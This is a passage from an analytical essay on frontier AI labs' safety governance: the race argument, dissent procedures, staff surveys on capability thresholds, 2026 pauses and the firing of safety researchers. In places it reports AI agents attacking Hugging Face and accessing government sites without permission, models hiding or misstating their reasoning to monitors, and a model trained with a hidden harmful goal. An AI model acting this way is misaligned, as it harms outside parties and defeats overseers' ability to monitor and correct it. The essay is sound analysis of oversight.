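- It has a real chance of leading, or of influencing whoever does.
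- By competing, it doesn't speed up the others so much that the benefit disappears.
- No better course is available, such as an international halt that the lab's participation makes less likely.

All of these have to be roughly true at once, and even then the benefit may be small. Suppose that disaster is 10% likely if the careful lab gets to superintelligence first and 15% likely if a rival does. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 15%. If it competes and leads 30% of the time, the risk is

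0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 15% = 13.5%.

Competing therefore lowers the risk by 1.5 points, but another strong competitor also makes everyone hurry. If the extra speed adds one point to the risk whoever leads, competing still lowers the risk by half a point, but if it adds two, the total is 15.5% and the careful lab should have stayed out.

The 1.5 points are the lab's chance of leading (30%) multiplied by the amount its care reduces the risk (5 points). Its staff have reasons to overestimate both numbers. Competitive pressure can also shrink the reduction in risk. According to Mint, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat a competitor, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. If the race raises the careful lab's own risk from 10% to 13%, the benefit of competing falls from 1.5 points to 0.6.

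### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith's long explanation of why he joined Anthropic is probably the most careful version of the race argument that a lab employee has published. He thinks no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He describes the best available plan as getting lucky or getting AI to solve the problem for us. In his view, better medicine and faster growth don't justify the danger, and a wiser world wouldn't allow any company to attempt this now. The only justification he accepts is that somebody else might build it anyway.

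He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study the newest models and publish what it finds, show other companies how to test for danger, and support regulation in a way that politicians take seriously. He believes Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that the benefits outweigh its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he notes that this comparison can mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, perhaps something more useful.

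Carlsmith does better on the restatement test than anyone else discussed here. He goes through the objections to working at a lab, including that it draws talent away from other places, restricts what people say and changes what they believe. He concedes part of most of them. He also says he worries more about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee or leader.

His conditions for leaving are less satisfactory. He says that being unable to write in public as much as he wants would be a strong reason to leave. He will also go if he decides joining was a mistake, though he thinks he is most likely to leave for more useful work elsewhere. None of these conditions mentions a particular test result or level of danger. He also says he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good, as long as his own work helped. That is reasonable for one person, but it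 means he could learn a great deal of bad news about Anthropic without having a reason to go. He accepts that Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race alone and wishes he were more confident that it would.

A reader asked him what conditions would justify that, and quoted an answer Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, had given to a similar question. Speaking only for himself, Karnofsky said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would consider whether a pause might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they might laugh at it and carry on. This is sensible, but it makes stopping depend on what competitors would do. If every lab reasons this way and expects the others to carry on, none will stop first, even if they would all prefer to stop.

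Carlsmith says that some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does, so a lab can't bargain with them by offering to hold back. That may be true of some, but staff at several competitors have since signed the July letter on pacing. The claim that the others will never agree therefore needs fresh evidence from time to time to keep it from becoming an excuse.

### Coxon's objection

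Coxon says people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves. He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take on everyone's behalf. In his posts, which NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* reproduces, he argues that trying to solve alignment at high speed "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". He doesn't dispute that there is a race, but he thinks people use fear of OpenAI and China too readily to justify going faster.

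This objection shifts the burden of proof. In the example above, the careful lab competes whenever its best guess favours competing, even by half a point. Coxon thinks a best guess isn't enough when the people bearing the risk haven't agreed to it and the estimate comes from the company that wants to proceed. We normally judge new drugs this way. A manufacturer has to show that its drug is safe and can't just say that a rival's would be worse. The comparison fails if the rival's drug will go on sale regardless. Coxon's answer is to stop rival labs too, if necessary with a temporary ban on making models more capable, but he admits that the world isn't on track to do this.

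Carlsmith agrees with much of this and supports a well-designed global ban. He and Coxon differ over what one person should do while there isn't one. Carlsmith thinks he can push for restraint from inside a lab and help make the models safer. Coxon seems to think that staying supports the race. Coxon's resignation drew more attention to the danger than most safety research does, which supports his choice, though a tenth such resignation would draw much less.

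Their disagreement also depends on how much good a partial improvement can do. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thezvi explains that Yudkowsky and Soares think politically moderate measures hardly change the outcome, so they would rather take a small chance of convincing people to do what would work. They expect nearly certain death whichever lab wins, so they don't see cutting the risk from 15% to 13.5% as a realistic option. Someone who holds that view has little reason to work at even the most careful lab, but someone who thinks the risk is 15% may have a good one. Whether the race argument works therefore depends largely on how hard the researcher thinks alignment is.

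### When several labs think they are the careful one

Coxon's description of Anthropic would have fitted other labs at other times. DeepMind's founders took the danger seriously from the start. After Google bought DeepMind, OpenAI's founders worried about Google controlling such powerful technology, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI over safety. Transformer's *Book Review* connects all three companies to Yudkowsky and his movement, and describes his warnings about the power of AI as intoxicating as well as alarming. Carlsmith says he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he thinks his work there reduces the risk.

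Only one lab can be the most careful, so if staff at several labs believe theirs is, some are mistaken. They may have come to this belief honestly, since a researcher who compares the labs and joins the one that looks safest will think it is the safest, and another researcher may value different things and choose differently. Two labs can also both be much more careful than a third. But since people tend to believe this about their own lab whether or not it is true, their belief is weak evidence for anyone else.

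The benefit of adding a careful lab also depends on how many there already are. Suppose again that the risk is 15% if a reckless company leads and 10% if a careful lab does, and that each careful lab adds one point by speeding up the race. Suppose also that one careful lab would lead 30% of the time, two would lead a combined 50%, and three a combined 60%. The total risk is then 14.5% with one careful lab (13.5% plus 1 point), 14.5% with two (12.5% plus 2), and 15% with three (12% plus 3), the same as with none. The second careful lab doesn't lower the total risk, and the third raises it, because it would often take the lead from labs that are just as careful.

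Researchers at the third lab could miss this if they compared themselves only with the reckless company. To use the race argument fairly, they would need to compare their lab with whichever company would lead without it, and that may be another lab whose researchers are also worried and make the same argument.

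## How labs handle disagreement inside the company

A researcher who decides that the AI race no longer justifies training or releasing a particular model has to convince the few people who can stop it. Each frontier lab publishes a safety framework that sets out which safeguards are needed for which dangerous capabilities. The framework also affects who hears an objection and whether they hear it before or after the decision.

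### From objection to decision at Anthropic

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed rules. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report on its models. Its specialists assess the risks and write a draft, then ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do with the models.

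They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that owns no Anthropic shares but can appoint most of the company's directors. Dissent reaches the board in writing, which is more than most companies promise. But it normally arrives after the decision, so a director who agrees with the critics would have to reopen the matter.

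An important exception applies if Anthropic thinks the danger from AI across the industry is high and its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals creating much of that danger anyway. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. This is the race argument again, and it makes sense to require more people to approve a decision that relies on it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the condition as a decision "partly based" on such reasoning, but under the current policy the reasoning must play "a major role". The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, so he presumably also judges whether the role is major. A researcher who thinks Anthropic is relying on the race argument in a report without admitting it would be asking him to give up his power to decide. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic founder, took the post in 2024. If he still holds it, both people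 who approve a report have founders' stakes in the company.

Anthropic's staff can also report that the company is breaking its policy, anonymously if they like, and can choose who receives the report. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports, and a complaint about the officer must go to at least one director. Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation. In February 2026 it gave staff a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026).

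These protections mainly help someone who thinks Anthropic has broken its rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate. Coxon's objection was about adequacy. A researcher who shares that objection can criticise the draft report, but can't report a violation if there hasn't been one.

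Anthropic shares the full report with at least 200 employees, about 4% of its staff, and a lightly redacted version with everyone who has ordinary clearance. This should help keep important facts from staying with one person, since someone who knows that a safeguard is late can check whether the report mentions it. It would help more if all these people saw the draft.

### OpenAI's committees and Paul Christiano

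OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains that an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the judgements made in these reviews, and that the Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of the OpenAI Foundation's board, may oversee them. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he chooses decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Some of this may change, because OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

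OpenAI's board committee is the stronger check. When the company reorganised in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release. A researcher who fails to persuade Sam Altman could therefore still stop a release, but the committee would first have to hear the objection and agree with it.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company had given him a formal warning after he sent directors a memo about weak security, and had later fired him. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the case might well make a cautious employee hesitate before writing to a director.

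In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who had left the company in 2021 and already shares many of the doomers' concerns, to the Foundation's board and the safety committee. He will also attend the board of OpenAI's commercial arm as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

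These numbers imply that he expects the danger to grow. At a constant 4% a year, the risk over three years would be 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. To reach 15%, the annual risk has to average nearly 6% in the second and third years. He warned readers not to treat the figures as the output of a precise or stable model. They are still more useful than most p(doom)s because he specified the event and the time span.

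Christiano can probably state the doomers' case in terms they would accept, and he has argued with Yudkowsky for years about where it goes wrong. A committee that includes him is less likely to dismiss a frightened researcher out of ignorance. His presence may also make it easier for other members to object, as the one honest helper did in Asch's experiment. But he said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices, and that people should judge the company by behaviour they can verify from outside. The committee doesn't publish its votes, so for now his appointment is better evidence of which views OpenAI's board is willing to hear than of how it will act.

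### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's process is harder to follow from outside. Its Frontier Safety Framework requires the company to make a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough, before releasing any model that has reached one of the framework's danger levels. Under the September 2025 version, an "appropriate governance function" must find this argument adequate. An earlier version named several bodies that might approve the company's response, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and a compliance council at Google.

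Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the AGI Safety Council. He has warned about extinction for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, so a worried researcher might get a better hearing there than the framework suggests. But that would depend on Legg rather than on a written rule, and the framework describes no equivalent of Anthropic's promise to send internal criticism to the board. DeepMind also has no foundation or trust above it. Its founders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and Google ended those talks in 2021. If the council and Google's management disagreed about a release, management would presumably win.

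### Paid critics and real dissenters

Anthropic employs some of its staff to challenge its safety claims. Evan Hubinger set up the company's alignment stress-testing team in January 2024 to look for ways its alignment methods and tests could fail. In 2025 the team reviewed a company report on the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging people's work. The team criticised parts of the argument but accepted the overall conclusion, and Anthropic published the review with the report.

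Psychologists have tested whether assigned criticism works as well as real disagreement. In studies published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had groups discuss a personal injury case. In some groups one member really held a minority view, while in others the experimenters openly asked a member to argue for that view as a devil's advocate. The groups with a real dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Groups with a devil's advocate did worse even when the other members knew that the advocate believed the view. In one of the studies, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original opinion.

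One explanation is that nobody has to change an assigned critic's mind, so people can listen politely, feel that they have considered the other side and carry on. A real dissenter is harder to ignore because they will still disagree after the meeting. Assigned critics are still better than none. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than when they received only an expert's recommendation.

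So a lab's paid critics should be people who are actually worried, as Hubinger is. They also have an advantage over Nemeth's devil's advocates, because they can run experiments. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model that hid a harmful goal, and the company's standard methods failed to remove it. With a result like that, it hardly matters whether the critic is sincere. Sincerity matters more when nobody can test the critic's claim by experiment, as with most arguments about superintelligence and any argument about whether the company should stop.

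Anthropic's internal critics mostly aren't real dissenters on whether the company should exist. They took jobs at a company that trains frontier models, so they presumably think its existence is at least defensible. People who believe it should close tend to work elsewhere. The internal critics can sincerely argue that a safeguard is inadequate, but they would be playing a role if they argued that Anthropic should close.

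Anthropic also does not appear to pay anyone to argue that its fears are exaggerated. In its policy, it commits to putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but makes no similar commitment for the case against. This is sensible when deciding whether to release a model, because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but it is a poor way to estimate p(doom). Researchers at Anthropic will meet skilled colleagues whose job is to find new ways for alignment to fail, but may never meet anyone whose job is to explain why a failure would not kill everyone. Giving a few genuine sceptics the same time and access would make the company's estimates more believable.

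### Asking staff whether a model has crossed a threshold

Labs sometimes use staff opinion directly in their risk assessments. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

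Anthropic first relied on automated tests, but its models became too good for the tests to rule anything out. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a forum critique, mentions a task on which Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup in one experimental set-up. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work. The main remaining evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff. The survey results are in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published a fourth set with Claude Mythos Preview.

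| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace a junior researcher? | Follow-up on "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | None said yes | Not needed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | None said it crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Five said yes, or probably within three months | All five changed or clarified their answers, leaving none |
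| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | One said yes, and four gave it even odds within three months | None |

Anthropic went back to the five people who were impressed by Opus 4.6 because some of them had also given answers that didn't fit that view, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task. Each turned out to have used an easier or different standard, or to think less of the model on reflection. Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model could become a replacement within three months.

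The system card doesn't describe a similar check on the other 11, some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. If the person who reported a 700% gain, which means getting eight times as much done, was among the 11, it would have been worth asking them why the model couldn't do a beginner's job.

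Checking only one kind of answer biases the result even if everyone is honest. If a company follows up only with people who said yes, its corrections can only lower the count. Suppose that 20 people take a survey and five of them think the model crosses the threshold. One of the five and three of the other 15 misread the question and give the opposite answer, so seven people say yes. If the company contacts those seven and corrects the three mistakes, it reports four. The true number is five, but nobody contacted the person who said no by mistake.

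The follow-up may also put pressure on people. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who noted that only 11 of the 16 had given a strong signal at first and saw a clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. An employee contacted about a surprising answer learns at least that the company didn't expect it. That doesn't mean that any of the other five gave in, and their explanations may have been accurate.

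The next survey suggests how much the follow-up mattered. Five of 18 people (28%) gave an answer at or near the threshold for Mythos Preview, compared with 31% for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up. This time Anthropic did not contact the five, so their answers stayed in the published result. The company said it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. That may be right, since they fell the time before, but a follow-up isn't neutral if everyone expects it to move the result in one direction.

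METR (2026), which reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, concluded that the Opus 4.6 survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing. A footnote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that one respondent never directly answered that the model had less than a 50% chance of becoming a replacement within three months. "None of the 16" was therefore too strong, and METR could find this out only because it had access to unpublished material.

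The decision rule was not very cautious either. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic would treat the threshold as uncrossed if most of the people it asked thought the model couldn't replace a junior researcher and most put their productivity gain below threefold. Seven of the 18 could have thought the model was already able to replace a junior researcher without changing the outcome. If that many had disagreed, Anthropic should probably have found out why before relying on the majority.

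The survey mattered less than it might have. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold had become difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold. Few companies would have published the five awkward answers. The current policy also has a different threshold, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. An individual employee is less able to judge whether a model has crossed this threshold, so the company will need better evidence than a survey.

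Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes that an outside organisation carry out such surveys and that Anthropic publish what particular leaders, such as Kaplan, believe. Both would help. An easier improvement would be to follow up with everyone who answers, or a random half of them, using an interviewer who doesn't know their original answers.

### The pauses of 2026 and the shelved model

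OpenAI has slowed its work several times since July 2026, which gives some evidence of whether its procedures can stop work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, gave two reasons. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its coming model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level for hacking in its framework. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said that people could not continue their work until the new requirements were met, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

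In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by accessing government websites without permission, and then paused training of its most advanced models. A week later it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns OpenAI's own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent in finishing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour.

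The pauses show that safety requirements can interrupt expensive work at OpenAI. But both followed incidents that had already affected people outside the company, so they don't show that an internal objection would have been enough. A pause in June, prompted by a researcher's warning that the test environments were too weak, would have been far better evidence of that. Some staff may have given such a warning, but there is no public record of one or of what became of it.

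GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example. OpenAI stopped the release because of its own tests and its researchers' concerns, before any customer had the model. But the decision was fairly easy. OpenAI was already selling an earlier version of Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main product. It also announced the delay a day before AI executives were to meet President Trump, when releasing a model with known faults would have looked especially bad. It would be a harder test of the procedures if researchers objected to a model that OpenAI needed to catch up with a rival.

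By November OpenAI had added more requirements. It now demands stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. Most of these changes address what went wrong in July. OpenAI has not said whether researchers who object are now more likely to be heard before something else goes wrong.

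### The dispute over stronger models

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, described a much larger disagreement. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and the sources said many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want the companies to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. Several employees said executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become, and some feared executives would put profits first.

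The sources are anonymous, and the article doesn't say how many of them work at each company. Anthropic alone has thousands of employees, so two dozen people can't show that "many" colleagues agree. Frightened people are also more likely to call a reporter. But besides describing their feelings, the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. In January, Jan Leike thought alignment was still easy, partly because people could read what models were thinking. If the sources are right, that advantage is disappearing, roughly as Hubinger expected. The companies could settle much of this by publishing how often their models hide or misstate their reasoning in tests.

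OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that neither company directly answered the complaint about profits.

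Anthropic is right about internal use. The attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test, not with a customer. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* also reports researchers' warnings that testing and using these systems internally carries risks. Stopping public releases would mainly reduce misuse by customers, but it would leave the danger of sabotage inside the lab, which worries Hubinger most. Only employees could then see what the strongest models do, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the doomers or the sceptics were right.

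Anthropic's policy covers some models that only its staff use. If the company decides that one poses much greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But 30 days is a long time if the model is already doing research, and employees who think nobody should have trained it can only object afterwards.

The complaint that executives are out of touch and Samuel Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority could both be true, though they seem to conflict. An executive may give a high p(doom) and still think the company must continue because of the race argument. A researcher who watches a model deceive its monitors may then think the executive doesn't understand the danger, when they actually disagree about what to do. Or executives may worry a lot about superintelligence in general but know too little about this month's tests. Sending them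 the raw results would fix that lack of knowledge but wouldn't settle a disagreement about what to do.

Commercial pressure is also becoming more visible. IBTimes UK cites a Yahoo Finance report that, in early trading on the day the Axios article appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time. The article may not have caused the fall, but a lower share price will make it harder for Dario Amodei to keep his promise not to give in to business pressure.

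### How much power researchers have

Some people think the formal procedures matter less than the labs' need to keep their best researchers. Curi reports that a small number of them have enormous influence over their employers. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. At Anthropic, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

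OpenAI gives a different explanation. Its spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that what the company sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. Both causes would have pushed in the same direction this year, so we can't tell from the bills which was stronger. Supporting a bill is also a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than stopping a training run. Most of Curi's examples are about politics, where researchers can win without delaying a product. GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of researchers' concerns affecting a product, but we don't know whether management gave way to the researchers or agreed with them.

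Some researchers also have more power than others. A famous scientist can credibly threaten to leave. The person who reads the monitoring logs may know more about a particular danger but be much easier to replace. On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and said they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair, but the firings probably frightened ordinary employees more than the scientists whom rivals want to hire.

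Threatening to leave is a poor way to oppose training itself. A researcher who quits OpenAI because its models are too dangerous and then joins another frontier lab has hurt OpenAI without slowing the industry much. To slow the industry, researchers at several companies would have to refuse the same kind of work at about the same time. The July letter showed that they can organise across companies, but it didn't commit its signatories to stop working.

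Researchers don't always use their power for caution. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman came back, which he did within days. Employees had several reasons, including loyalty and the board's failure to explain itself adequately, but they were also waiting for a sale of shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The staff defeated a board that had the legal power to overrule the chief executive. Christiano and his fellow committee members would have to consider whether staff could defeat them too before blocking a model that most of OpenAI's employees wanted to release.

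Opinion inside the labs has probably changed since then. Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, wrote that people he knows at the labs began to change their attitude in June, as models became more persistent in internal tests. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the letter and the November dispute. If it is right, employees might now support a board that stopped a release, at least at a company whose models had already caused an incident.

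Researchers' bargaining power may not last, because it depends on their skills being scarce and the labs are trying to automate their work. Christiano notes OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to take over AI research completely within 18 months, though he thinks it could take from several months to several years. Once that happens, a lab could lose a dozen of its best people and keep training. Researchers who want rules that require the board to see objections before a training run begins, or that leave dissenting survey answers unchanged, have a better chance of getting them while the labs still need their work.

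## What researchers may say in public

Staff at frontier labs can usually say publicly that AI may kill everyone, but they are much less free to describe what they have seen their employer's models do. Outsiders therefore hear many estimates of the danger but little of the evidence behind them, which makes it hard to judge whether researchers have weighed that evidence fairly.

### Review of papers

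Researchers at most large companies need approval before they publish a paper. Reviewers check for trade secrets and mistakes, but they can also object to the conclusions. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, worked with several colleagues on a paper about the harms of large language models. They argued, among other things, that people credit these models with intelligence when the models only reproduce patterns in text.

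Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025) recount in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* that a Google manager told the Google employees who had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to retract the paper or take their names off it. Margaret Mitchell signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Timnit Gebru asked for an explanation and said she would resign at a later date if Google didn't give one. Google accepted her resignation immediately, which she calls a firing. About two months later it dismissed Mitchell, citing violations of its code of conduct and security rules.

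Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper a day before the deadline and had ignored too much relevant work. That may be true, but reviewers who find gaps normally ask the authors to fill them. Feldman and colleagues suspect that Google looked for a reason to dismiss Mitchell, though their only evidence is the timing. Reuters found better evidence of interference that December. Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had told some authors to strike a positive tone.

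The best-known case of a lab suppressing research concerns a sceptical argument. Gebru and Mitchell, who were not doomers, co-wrote the paper that gave capability sceptics the phrase "stochastic parrots", which people still use to dismiss language models.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. DeepMind replied that its teams could still publish. Restrictions like these withhold evidence that would help both doomers and sceptics, since a new technique suggests that progress is fast and a weakness in Gemini suggests that it isn't.

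WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left, and that the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. OpenAI said the team's work was rigorous and covered disruption as well as benefits.

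None of these disputes was about extinction. DeepMind's alignment team published its ratings of Yudkowsky's arguments without apparent trouble, and Hubinger turned an internal Anthropic document into a public essay. Companies seem to object more to papers that criticise a product or reveal something useful to a rival than to papers about extinction.

### Confidentiality and the OpenAI dismissals

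Employees also promise to keep company information secret, including much of what they know about unreleased models. Labs have good reasons to insist on this, since rivals and foreign governments want their designs. Doomers should want some secrecy too, because a leaked design could help a less careful company catch up. But secrecy also covers facts the public would need to judge the danger.

The clearest case began with an argument about whether people can still read what models are thinking. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a paper urging companies to preserve this ability, and both later joined OpenAI. In summer 2026 staff at several companies discussed new designs that would reason for longer but write less down. Balesni proposed that the industry agree to avoid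 them.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what happened next. Balesni says he gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research a version of his proposal without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. METR then hired Greenblatt to help investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak dealt with him as part of OpenAI's team for that inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak.

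OpenAI's security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI fired all three on 1 October. In its first statement, reported in KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the company said they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures".

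The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR but gave no details. He added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

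On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they said they had kept board members and senior executives informed of their outside contacts. They asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable and go ahead with its plans for outside auditors. The next day OpenAI agreed with much of this, but said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full reply, in which OpenAI says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns.

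The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed after a leak inquiry had all criticised the industry in public. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and another in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. The dismissals look suspicious, but an honest inquiry might well have ended the same way, because the people who talk most to outside safety groups tend to be the most worried. The researchers' posts therefore can't settle whether OpenAI punished them for their opinions. Evidence of what they shared could settle it, but OpenAI has given no details.

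The firings can discourage other staff in either case. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Even if OpenAI enforces its rule strictly but fairly, the rule will mostly affect worried researchers, since those who aren't worried have less reason to call METR. thezvi suggests that OpenAI could undo some of the damage by writing clear rules for contact with outside groups, as the three researchers asked.

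Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about the case on 29 October. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they asked him to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why this was a reason to fire them. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If so, the employees raised the right objection early but didn't persuade the executives, and the public learned of it only after the attack.

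### Exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI restricted what many of its staff could say even after they left. Departing staff had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares that had already vested.

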